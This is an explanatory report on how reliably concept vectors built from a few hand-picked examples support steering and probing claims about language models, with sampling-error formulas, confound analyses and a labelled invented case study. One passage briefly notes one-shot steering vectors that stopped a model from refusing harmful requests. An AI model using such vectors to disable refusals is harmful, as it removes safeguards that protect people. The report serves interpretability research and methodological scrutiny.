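# Judging steering and probing results when the concept vectors come from a few hand-picked examples

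## Concept vectors and the claims made from them

A concept vector is a direction in the internal activations of a language model that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty, formality or support for a political party. They compute it from a set of example texts and use it in two ways. In steering, they add the vector to the model's activations while it generates text and check whether the output expresses the concept more strongly. In probing, they measure how far the activations for a given text point along the vector to estimate whether the concept is present. Both uses rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts as directions in their activations.

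A researcher who can think of six honest people and six dishonest ones can have a vector for honesty, and a few striking outputs, the same afternoon. The researcher can then easily go on to claim that the model represents honesty as a direction, or that language models represent character traits that way. Whether the examples support either claim depends on how the researcher picked them, what else they have in common, and what the researcher compared the results with.

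### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each a block of computation with its own learned weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a representation of political party inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers. The model represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer.

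A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + update from layer ℓ

The state at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and usually credit this description to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

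This additive structure makes steering possible. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 18, the remaining 14 layers process it like any other update. Tam chose layer 18 for roughly this reason. No later layers would process a change made at the last layer, and at layer 14 the signal for party had only begun to stabilize.

### From example texts to a direction

Write h(x) for the activation vector that text x produces at one chosen layer, either at its last token or averaged over its tokens. Take n₊ texts in which the concept is present and n₋ texts in which it is absent. The difference in means is

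v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

A toy example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows what the subtraction does. Suppose two texts with the concept give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with mean (4, 1, 1), and two texts without it give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), with mean (1, 2, 1). Then v = (3, −1, 0). The third number varies from text to text, but its mean is the same in both groups, so it cancels. The −1 comes entirely from one text, the only one whose middle number isn't 1. It may have nothing to do with the concept, and four texts are too few to tell.

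Researchers often write the texts as contrast pairs, two texts meant to differ only in whether the concept is present. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same v. The pairs rarely differ in the concept alone. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter, which also changes the medium and the audience. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists more unintended differences, including length, syntax and answer format, any of which can end up in the vector.

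In this report, an "example" is a single text or contrast pair used to compute a concept vector. A "named exemplar" is an example identified by a name or a single word, such as a person, a character or a noun. The model may know it from training.

The number of examples used to build a concept vector varies widely. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares common methods. Activation Addition takes the difference within a single pair of examples, Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, and Representation Engineering uses the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), each vector comes from one prompt asking the model to talk about a word, minus the average over 100 unrelated nouns. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*,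 had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of a concept. They report that vectors from eight stories a side already sort new stories well, though the vectors' direction is still unstable. They also treat a concept and its opposite as one unit, because contrasting honesty with deception can give a different vector from contrasting honesty with tact.

To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine:

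cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Direction agreement is the cosine between two concept vectors for the same concept, each built from a separate set of examples. The cosine is u · v / (|u| |v|), where the dot product u · v multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy case, if a second researcher uses her own examples and gets (3, 1, 0), the dot product with (3, −1, 0) is 8, both lengths are √10, and the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8.

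### Steering and probing

Steering replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept. When Tam pushed the model in the Democratic direction, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American. A push the other way gave "a nightmare for taxpayers".

If α is too large, the model produces gibberish. How strong a push a given α produces also depends on the length of v. Scherbakov and colleagues rescale v to length 1 and multiply it by the average length of the model's activations, so α = 0.25 is a push a quarter as long as a typical activation. Tam's pushes were 15 to 30% of that average length. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly uses α = 4, but without rescaling the vectors this way, so its pushes are not necessarily 16 times as strong as a push at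 α = 0.25. Researchers measure a vector's effect by running the same test prompts with and without it and comparing the outputs.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes a score

s(h) = w · h + b

and predicts that the concept is present when the score passes a threshold. The weights w can be the concept vector itself, or the researcher can fit them to labelled texts, usually by logistic regression. A common summary of how well the scores sort texts is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

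AUROC = P(s(h⁺) > s(h⁻)), with ties counting half

Tam fitted probes to 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The score is how often a method correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. At layer 18 the fitted weights scored 0.945, while the plain difference in means scored 0.715. The layer contained information about party, but the line between the two party averages was a poor way to read it.

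A vector that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on both tasks. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but asking for the concept in the prompt changed the output more successfully than every vector tested.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose someone adds an honesty vector and the replies become more honest. Four different claims can follow:

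1. Effect: this vector changes this output.
2. Specificity: the change is specific to the concept.
3. Representation: the model represents the concept this way.
4. Generality: the same holds for concepts of this kind in general.

Showing that a vector changes a model's output requires only a comparison of steered and unsteered outputs, but the claim must specify the type of output. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B along personality traits such as extraversion. The vectors reliably shifted the model's choices when it had to pick five self-descriptions from a list of ten, but they had limited influence on its open-ended writing.

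To establish specificity, the researcher has to show that the concept made the difference, usually by comparing v with null directions such as random vectors of the same length. The researcher also has to check what else changed. When Tam steered the model rightward, it attributed to a real congressman a quotation that she could not trace to him. This may be a side effect of the party vector, but it may also come from any disturbance at that layer or from the model's ordinary behavior, because the model invented a newspaper byline on another prompt when she removed the party direction altogether.

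The representation claim goes further because it concerns how the model computes without intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a successful steering vector as a "control handle". It moves the behaviour, but it may mix several concepts, other vectors may do the same job, and it may work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. To support the representation claim, they would want the vector to keep working on different kinds of text and, ideally, to combine with the model's other computations as a real internal variable would. Tam's results illustrate the difference between a control handle and the model's full representation. After she removed the party direction, several completions still leaned left or right. One of her explanations is that partisanship takes up more than one dimension,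 in which case she had found a handle on only part of the representation.

Probing has a similar limitation. Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the probe's accuracy shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property. Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

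Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is about wording and does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

Generality is separate from the other three. A study of hundreds of concepts might establish that steering usually has an effect without showing how the model represents them. One well-controlled case can establish that a vector of this kind can shift at least one trait in this model, but not how many other traits behave the same way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an old distinction from psychology between describing an individual case and drawing general conclusions,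 and notes that the second requires a sample representative of the population. Steering gives particular reason for caution because concepts are known to differ in how they respond to it. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, review experiments in which many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength, and some moved in the opposite direction to the one intended.

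### What a study samples

Every study of this kind samples three things: the examples used to build each vector, the concepts, and the test prompts. Having many of one does not make up for having few of another.

| Study | Examples behind one vector | Concepts | Test of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 2,000 stories | 1,036 concept pairs | 24 prompts per pair |
| Wu and colleagues | 144 texts | 500 per task | 10 prompts per concept |
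| Frising and Balcells | 406 fictional characters | 5 traits | a choice among ten statements, and open-ended writing |
| Tam | 190,491 tweets | 1 (political party) | 150 prompts |

Tam's vector rests on by far the most text, and her study still covers a single concept.

Size is only half of it. In random sampling, the researcher first fixes a population and then lets chance choose from it, with known probabilities. That is what makes the error calculable. For n independent draws, the expected squared error of an average is

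bias² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance in the population. Random sampling keeps the bias at zero, and more draws shrink the rest. Someone who picks examples by hand takes the ones that come to mind, which are likely to be the famous, extreme and clear-cut ones. If those also give stronger vectors, the average is biased, and picking six more the same way leaves the bias where it was. Trott's comparison is with cognitive science, where researchers long drew conclusions about human minds from samples in which English speakers from Western industrialized countries were heavily overrepresented.

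Even large studies involve selection. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their 1,036 pairs for relevance to AI safety. A language model drafted 32 test prompts for each pair, and they kept 24 usable ones. Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from an existing list of descriptions of features inside the model, which is a narrow but well-defined population. Such selection matters a great deal when a researcher writes about "concepts" or "traits" without saying which ones. It matters little for an existence claim, which she can support with the most favourable case she can find.

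### An invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether a language model represents character traits as directions. It picks five traits: honesty, courage, generosity, patience and modesty. For each trait, the team thinks of six public figures known for having it and six known for lacking it, and matches them into six contrast pairs. It puts every name into the same short sentence, records the activations at one middle layer, and averages the differences within the six pairs to get the vector for that trait.

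The team then tests all five vectors on the same 200 prompts, with and without steering, and a judge marks whether each reply shows the trait. Averaged over the five traits, steering raises the share of replies that show the trait by 12 percentage points. The team concludes that language models represent character traits as linear directions.

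## How much the vector depends on which examples were drawn

The team's honesty vector comes from twelve people. A second team building an honesty vector would choose different people and get a different vector. If the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, the choice of people would hardly matter. A short calculation predicts how closely two such vectors should agree for a given number of examples, and recent measurements can be used to check the prediction.

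### Expected agreement between two sets of examples

Treat the contrast pairs as independent random draws from a large population of possible pairs. Hand-picked pairs don't meet this assumption, but the random case isolates the part of the problem that comes from luck alone. Pair i gives the difference

d_i = h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)

Let μ be the true mean difference, which is the average of these differences over the whole population. With unlimited pairs, a researcher would get exactly μ. Let T be the total variance of a single difference d_i, meaning the average squared distance between d_i and μ.

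A vector from n pairs is v = μ + e, where e is the sampling error. The error is zero on average, and its average squared length is T/n. A vector u from a separate set of n pairs has its own error f. The dot product of the two is

u · v = |μ|² + μ · e + μ · f + e · f

The last three terms average zero, which leaves |μ|². The errors do not drop out of the lengths, though. The squared length of each vector is |μ|² + T/n on average, so both vectors are longer than μ, and the extra length of one has nothing to do with the extra length of the other. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives

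direction agreement ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + T/n) = 1 / (1 + r/n), with r = T/|μ|²

The ratio r is the noise in one pair divided by the signal. It also equals the number of pairs at which agreement reaches 0.5. Agreement of 0.9 requires nine times as many pairs.

The cosine between v and the true direction μ is 1/√(1 + r/n), the square root of the cosine between two estimated vectors, because only v contains an error. If two estimated vectors have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.6 with μ.

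The formula is an approximation that works well when the examples differ from one another in many directions. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, such as text length, the cosine varies widely from one draw to the next, so a single comparison is unreliable.

### Checking the formula on synthetic stories

Data from Scherbakov and colleagues can be used to test this. For each of 1,036 concept pairs, they described the contrast in one or two sentences. A language model then invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each concept, with the same characters and circumstances. They repeated this in five languages and ten genres, from diary to news report, using two models as writers. They computed a vector for each story by averaging the activations over all its tokens except the first 50.

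They measured direction agreement in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With eight stories a side, two separately built vectors agreed at 0.39 to 0.47. Solving the formula for r at the midpoint, 0.43, gives

r = 8 × (1/0.43 − 1) ≈ 10.6

With that value the formula gives 0.92 for 128 stories a side, and the study reports 0.91 to 0.93. The formula is less accurate for larger samples. For the agreement between two halves of 500 stories a side, the formula gives 0.98, but the reported figure is 0.994 to 0.995, which means the noise is about a quarter of what the formula gives.

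The likely reason is how the samples were drawn, which the appendix describes. Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides independently for the samples of 8 and 128, but kept each story with its counterpart when they split the full set into halves and quarters. When the stories are matched, whatever the shared setup adds to both activations cancels in the subtraction. With independent draws, one side may by chance get more letters or more stories in Russian, and that difference ends up in the vector. The matched figures imply an r of about 2.5 to 3.0 for both quarters of 250 and halves of 500, as they should if the formula holds. Scherbakov and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of matching, so this explanation is an inference, but the choice of layers can't be the cause because it is the same in both comparisons.

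| Stories a side | How the sides were drawn | Formula, r = 10.6 | Formula, r = 2.75 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | 0.36 | 0.69 | – |
| 8 | independently | 0.43 (fitted) | 0.74 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | independently | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | in matched pairs | 0.96 | 0.989 | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | in matched pairs | 0.98 | 0.994 | 0.994–0.995 |

For the invented team's six pairs, the agreement could therefore be 0.36 or 0.69, depending on how much noise the pairing removes. Arranging twelve names into six pairs removes none by itself, because the difference in means is the same however the honest and dishonest people are matched. Pairing reduces the noise only if the two people in a pair share things that vary from pair to pair, such as profession, country and period. Two stories with the same setup have far more in common than two people matched in this way.

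Both values of r also come from stories of several hundred words, and r may be quite different for a name in a short sentence. They are typical values across 1,036 concept pairs, but pairs whose two sides use similar words need more examples before their vectors settle. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% in all three models. The team has started with a hard trait, and it needs to measure r on its own examples.

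### Why a vector can classify before its direction settles

With eight stories on each side, the same vectors already sorted new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. It seems odd that two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.43 both do this well.

A probe only has to put the scores in the right order. If v = μ + e, the score of a new text is

v · h = μ · h + e · h

The gap between the average scores of the two classes is v · μ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the gap stays close to |μ|². The term e · h adds noise to every score without favouring either class. If texts varied equally in all directions, the gap in standard deviations would shrink by the factor 1/√(1 + r/n), which is 0.66 for eight stories. For example, if a perfect vector put the classes three standard deviations apart, the eight-story vector would put them about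 two apart, and the AUROC for normally distributed scores would fall only from 0.98 to 0.92.

With 128 stories, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997. From that range, the predicted AUROC with eight stories is 0.93 to 0.97, but Scherbakov and colleagues found somewhat lower values. Texts vary more in some directions than in others, and the sampling error is largest in the directions where they vary most, which is also where it harms the scores most.

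The vectors also worked on kinds of text that were not used to build them. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or writing model at a time, built the vector from the remaining stories, and used it to classify the held-out ones. The median AUROC was at least 0.997 for a new language, 0.999 for a new genre and 0.993 for a new writing model. This test is easier than it sounds because all the stories are synthetic and follow the same descriptions.

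A high AUROC on new texts is therefore weak evidence that different examples would give much the same direction. But the AUROC from a small pilot can show which concepts will need many examples. Across concept pairs, the AUROC at eight stories had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the agreement between vectors from 250 stories.

### How many pairs steering studies need

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how steering vectors converge as contrast pairs are added. He used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he built a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors built from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95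 at 150, and he concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of them.

Two researchers with separate sets of 100 pairs should expect less than 0.9. Braun drew each subset from the same 500 pairs that make up the reference, so part of the error is common to both vectors. The reference is also much less noisy than a second set of 100 would be. For a subset of m pairs out of M, the expected cosine is

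√((1 + r/M) / (1 + r/m))

A dataset that just reaches 0.9 with m = 100 and M = 500 has an r of about 31. For that dataset, vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs would agree at about 0.76, and a vector from 100 pairs would agree with a reference from 500 different pairs at 0.85. Datasets above 0.9 do better. Braun used 250 pairs per vector by default, and vectors from two separate sets of that size would agree at 0.89 for the borderline dataset.

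He also found that the vector steered more strongly and pushed fewer answers the wrong way in datasets where the single differences pointed more nearly along their average (a smaller r). He doesn't use r himself, but this finding relates it to steering as well as to reproducibility. The finding is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model. It gives a researcher some reason to expect weak steering from a concept whose examples give differences that point in very different directions.

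### Adding only reference examples

Examples of a concept are often scarce, while ordinary text to contrast them with is plentiful. Researchers take advantage of this when they compute concept activation vectors, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. The researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish n examples of the concept from N random examples and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.

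Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how the vector varies with the random examples when the concept examples stay fixed. For the difference in means, the proof takes a few lines. The mean of the concept examples is a constant, so all the variance comes from the mean of the N random ones:

total variance of v = T_random / N

T_random is the total variance of a single random example. For logistic regression, let β_N be the vector from N random examples and β_∞ its limit. Under some conditions, √N (β_N − β_∞) provably approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. These conditions include that random examples lie on every side of the concept mean and that the vector has a limit. The variance again falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth. In experiments on images, tables, text and image–text models, with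 N between 10 and 300, the variance fell at roughly this rate.

The limit β_∞ still depends on the n concept examples. Someone who picked six other examples would approach a different limit. In the terms of the agreement formula, the squared error has two parts,

T_concept/n + T_random/N

and a larger N shrinks only the part with N in it. Take r = 10.6 again and suppose that both sides contribute equally. With six examples on each side, agreement is 0.36. With six concept examples and unlimited random ones, it rises to 0.53 and stops there. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead, the vectors became steadier as that number grew.

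A result can be unsteady even when the vector is steady. Kim and colleagues used their vectors to compute a score called TCAV. With stripes as the concept and zebras as the class, for example, the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the stripes vector raises the model's zebra score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, while the vector itself kept getting steadier. They put this down to pictures for which the step makes almost no difference, because a tiny change in the vector can turn a small increase into a small decrease and so change whether the picture counts toward the score.

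Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, extended the analysis and treated the concept examples as random too. They modelled the measured effect of the step on one picture as a normal variable with mean m and variance σ²/N. The chance of a positive vote is then

P(vote is positive) = Φ(√N m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For m = 0 the chance is one half for every N, so more data never settles the vote. They propose replacing the vote with a number between 0 and 1 that stays near one half when the measured effect is close to zero. One version gives the probability that the true effect is positive, assuming no prior preference for any value. This helps, but it doesn't make a truly neutral concept look neutral every time. At m = 0 that version is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, which lowers the variance from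 1/4 to 1/12.

The two groups disagree about how to use a fixed number of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them, computing several vectors and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that each of those vectors is noisier and that the averaged score moves toward one half. They would compute one vector from all the random examples and use the smooth score. Their argument relies on the normal model and applies only to TCAV scores. For steering, which needs one good vector, Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend computing a single vector from as many random examples as possible.

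The hypothetical team has a similar problem, because its judge marks each reply as either showing the trait or not. Some replies will be close calls, and because all 200 test prompts use the same honesty vector, a slightly different vector would change many of those verdicts at once. Adding more prompts would not average this out, but rating each reply on a graded scale would make it less severe.

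### Different vectors with the same effect

Vectors that agree poorly can still steer the model. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction. Scaled to the same length as the perfect vector, each pushes the model 60% as far along that direction. Both may steer well, especially at a higher strength, though a larger push also adds more error.

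Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included worked examples, and some already contained the answer. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

Even one example can be enough. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) used gradient descent on a single prompt to adjust a vector until it produced the behaviour they wanted, without averaging any activations. Some vectors found this way also worked on other prompts, including vectors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. The agreement formula does not cover this method, which searches directly for a vector that changes the output, while a difference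 in means only describes how two groups of texts differ.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) reported in a blog post that they had found more than 800 steering vectors that each made a model write code. They constructed the vectors to be perpendicular to one another, so the cosine similarity between any two is zero. Perhaps the model's later layers respond to many different steering vectors in much the same way, or perhaps the behaviour has many separate triggers.

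These results leave intact the weakest of the four claims, that a particular vector changes a particular output, because a researcher can test that without knowing how the vector was made. They make the representation claim harder to defend. If hundreds of perpendicular vectors produce the same behaviour, the success of one of them is poor evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the behaviour. Low agreement also matters when a researcher interprets a vector, for example by comparing the honesty vector with the courage vector, because half of what she compares may be sampling error.

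### Split-half and leave-one-out checks

A researcher can estimate how closely vectors from different draws would agree by randomly splitting the examples she already has into two halves, computing a vector from each, and taking the cosine between them. Examples that share a source, such as two sentences about the same person, have to go into the same half, because splitting them up would inflate the cosine.

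Six pairs allow ten different splits into three and three. Suppose the invented team tries all ten for honesty and gets an average cosine of 0.20. That is the agreement for vectors from three pairs, and the full vector uses six. The formula gives the correction for doubling the number of pairs:

agreement at 2n = 2c / (1 + c), where c is the agreement at n

For c = 0.20 the result is 0.33, so the honesty vector has a cosine of about 0.58 with the direction that unlimited pairs of this kind would give. The implied r is 12, so the team would need about 108 pairs to reach an agreement of 0.9. These numbers are rough because all ten splits reuse the same six pairs, but they are precise enough to distinguish 0.33 from 0.9.

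The team cannot judge from the cosine alone whether its steering result depends on which examples were drawn. It also has to repeat the steering test with the vectors from each half of the examples, scaled to the same length. If the effect appears with both halves of most splits, the low cosine matters less.

In a leave-one-out check, the researcher drops one pair at a time and recomputes the vector from the rest. Each recomputed vector will have a high cosine with the full vector even if the pairs contain no signal, because the two share five of the six pairs. The expected cosine is about 0.94 with r = 12, and √(5/6), or about 0.91, with no signal at all. Cosines above 0.9 for every leave-one-out vector are therefore almost no evidence of a signal.

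The steering effect is the main result to track as each pair is left out in turn. Suppose the honesty vector, built from six pairs, raises the share of honest replies by 15 percentage points. If leaving out any of five pairs keeps the effect between 13 and 16 points, but leaving out the sixth cuts it to 6, the result depends largely on the two people in that pair. The team should find out what is special about them before it makes claims about honesty.

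Neither check detects a bias that all the chosen examples share. In the formula, μ is the average over the population the examples come from, which here is the people the team thinks of. As the team adds more of them, the directions computed from the two halves will become more similar, but they may not converge on the direction for honesty. Wenkmann and Garreau similarly warn that a larger set of concept examples can still represent the concept poorly.

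The two writing models each produced 500 synthetic stories a side for every concept pair, from the same descriptions and in the same languages and genres. If sampling error were the only difference, vectors from two matched sets of that size would agree at about 0.994. The vectors from the two writers agreed at only about 0.87. Nearly all of the difference comes from which model wrote the stories, so another thousand stories from each would not remove it.

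To look for this kind of bias, the team needs examples that someone else chose in another way, for instance by drawing names at random from a published list. It can then separate the bias from the noise by dividing the agreement between the two sets by the agreement within them:

cos(μ_A, μ_B) ≈ c_AB / √(c_A c_B)

Here c_AB is the cosine between the vectors from sets A and B, and c_A and c_B are the corrected split-half figures. If the second set also has a split-half figure of 0.33 and the two honesty vectors have a cosine of 0.15, their estimated cosine would be only about 0.45 even with unlimited examples from both sources.

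## What hand-picked examples share besides the concept

Suppose five of the team's six honest people lived before 1900, but only one of the six dishonest people did, because the team happened to think mostly of long-dead statesmen for the first group and people in recent news for the second. The honesty vector would then also point from recent people toward historical ones.

### How a shared property gets into the vector

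Write the activation for a text x as a sum:

h(x) = h₀ + c(x) a + s(x) b + ε(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if not, and s(x) does the same for some other property, such as being long, being formal or naming a historical person. The vectors a and b are what the concept and the property add to the activation. The last term is everything else, and it averages zero. Let p₊ be the share of positive examples with the property and p₋ the share of negative ones. The difference in means is then

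v = a + (p₊ − p₋) b + e

where e is the sampling error from the previous section. The expected squared distance between v and a is

(p₊ − p₋)² |b|² + T/n

Adding examples shrinks only the second term. For the honesty vector, p₊ − p₋ = 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3, so the vector contains two thirds of the historical direction however many pairs the team uses. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between v and a levels off at 0.83.

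If every example has the same property, both with and without the concept (p₊ = p₋ = 1), that property cancels out of the concept vector v, provided it adds the same amount in both cases. If the concept and the property together add something extra, d, then v = a + d, where a is the contribution of the concept alone. For example, a team that used only politicians would get a direction for honesty in politicians, which may differ from the direction for honesty in nurses.

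Filtering the activations can still leave in a property that the positive examples happen to share. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features. It keeps the features whose average strength differs most between the positive and negative texts and drops the rest. This removes noise that is similar in both groups, but the filter tends to keep a property found mostly in the positive texts, because that property differs between the groups just as the concept does. The gains from removing noise were also uneven. With difference-in-means vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four filter settings raised the success rate for sycophancy from 16% to 26%, but even the best setting for refusal lowered it from 34% to 32%. Each figure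 comes from 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by two percentage points.

### The same vector with the answers relabelled

Multiple-choice questions can give every positive example the same answer letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects a vector, using NormBank, a dataset in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Both texts in a pair had the same setting and behaviour, so the content was well matched. But every prompt listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C, and the researchers took the activation just before the answer. For the vector from taboo to expected, the right answer was therefore C in every positive example and A in every negative one.

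One study built vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected) in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector came from up to 2,048 pairs, so sampling error was a minor concern. The study then kept the vectors fixed and changed only how the model had to answer new questions.

| Condition | Possible answers | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected | 4.94 |
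| Reversed | A = expected, B = normal, C = taboo | 0.00 |
| Direct | the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" | 5.49 |
| Opaque | invented words such as "dax", with a key giving their meanings | 4.71 |

To get these figures, Gao and colleagues measured how much steering raised the log probability of the answer the vector should favour, minus that of the answer it should disfavour. They repeated this with five random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to the length of the concept vector, and subtracted the random vectors' effect. They divided the average difference by its standard deviation across test pairs, then averaged the results over the random vectors and the twelve combinations of model and contrast. An effect of 4.94 means that the gain over a random vector was about five times its usual variation from pair to pair. The scale differs between conditions, so 5.49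 is not evidence of a stronger effect than 4.94.

The five random vectors worked as controls, and the choice among them hardly changed the original effect, which ranged from 4.84 to 5.06. But they could not reveal the problem with the letters. A researcher who tested only the original condition would have seen a large effect, well above all five controls.

Vectors that still push toward the old letters after the reversal can produce an average effect of zero. Suppose each vector raises one letter's score by u, lowers another's by u and leaves the third alone. The vector from taboo to expected raises C and lowers A. After the reversal, expected is A and taboo is C, so the margin changes by −2u. For each of the other two contrasts, one of the two relevant letters moves the right way and the other doesn't move, so the margin changes by +u. The average over the three contrasts is zero, even though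 two of the three are positive. At that rate, eight of the twelve combinations would have positive effects, and Gao and colleagues found six to eight, depending on the random vector. On a stricter split of the data, they measured the push toward the old letters directly and found that it was 3.19 in log-probability units in the reversed condition, while the push toward the right meaning was 0.02.

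Letters cannot explain the direct and opaque results, because those answers contain no letters. The vectors must also have contained something closer to the meaning. Part of the direct effect may be a push toward particular words, since a vector built from the label words alone moved the direct answers by 2.62 and the others by at most 0.28. The opaque condition is better evidence of meaning, but the key printed in the appendix lists the meanings in the order taboo, normal, expected, so a push toward the third item in a list could account for some of the effect.

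Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows on the screen and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In all four models, the push followed the letter more than the row. The push was weaker with other symbols. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. The letter also outweighed the meaning in three of the models, while in Qwen the meaning was stronger. On a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the meaning outweighed the letter on average across the models, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether the letter or the meaning will have more influence.

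Gao and colleagues tried a remedy suggested by the algebra. They built a vector under each of the six possible assignments of letters to labels and averaged the six. Every letter then occurs equally often on both sides, so p₊ − p₋ is zero for each letter. Averaged across the models, the letter had led the meaning by 0.58, but with the new vector it trailed by 0.96, although it kept a small lead in Mistral. The gain in the original condition fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain with direct answers rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Someone who tested only the original format would have rejected the better vector. They tested the new vector on the same six assignments they used to build it, so how well it works with unfamiliar answer formats is less certain.

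### Correct answers and likely answers

Rotating the letters still leaves a property of the answers themselves. On questions that a model usually gets right, the correct answer is also the one it finds most likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that vectors for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering mostly reflect this likelihood. They define an answer's basin as all the outputs that lead to it, and its mass as their total probability:

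m_q(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every output y that gives answer a to question q

Two different solutions that end in 12 both add to the mass of 12. In most of their experiments, Yu and colleagues estimated mass over a fixed list of options, averaging over different orders of the list.

To separate correctness from likelihood, they chose two sets of 80 question pairs. The correct answer was much more likely than the wrong one in the aligned set and much less likely in the conflict set. They computed the usual correct-minus-wrong vector from each set, for two models and for science, social-bias and safety questions. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the aligned and conflict vectors pointed in opposing directions.

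The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Write the two vectors as m + δ and m − δ, where m is what they have in common, including anything specific to correctness, and δ is the part that changes sign with likelihood. Yu and colleagues chose the axes by principal component analysis (PCA), which normally finds the directions in which the data vary most around their average. The two sets differ along δ, while m is the same in both and adds no variation. The plot can therefore leave m out and show two exactly opposite arrows. If m is perpendicular to δ and twice as long, the cosine between the full vectors is

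(|m|² − |δ|²) / (|m|² + |δ|²) = (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6

The cosine in the full space would show which case applies. The two sets also come from opposite extremes, and questions that a model gets confidently wrong may be unusual in other ways.

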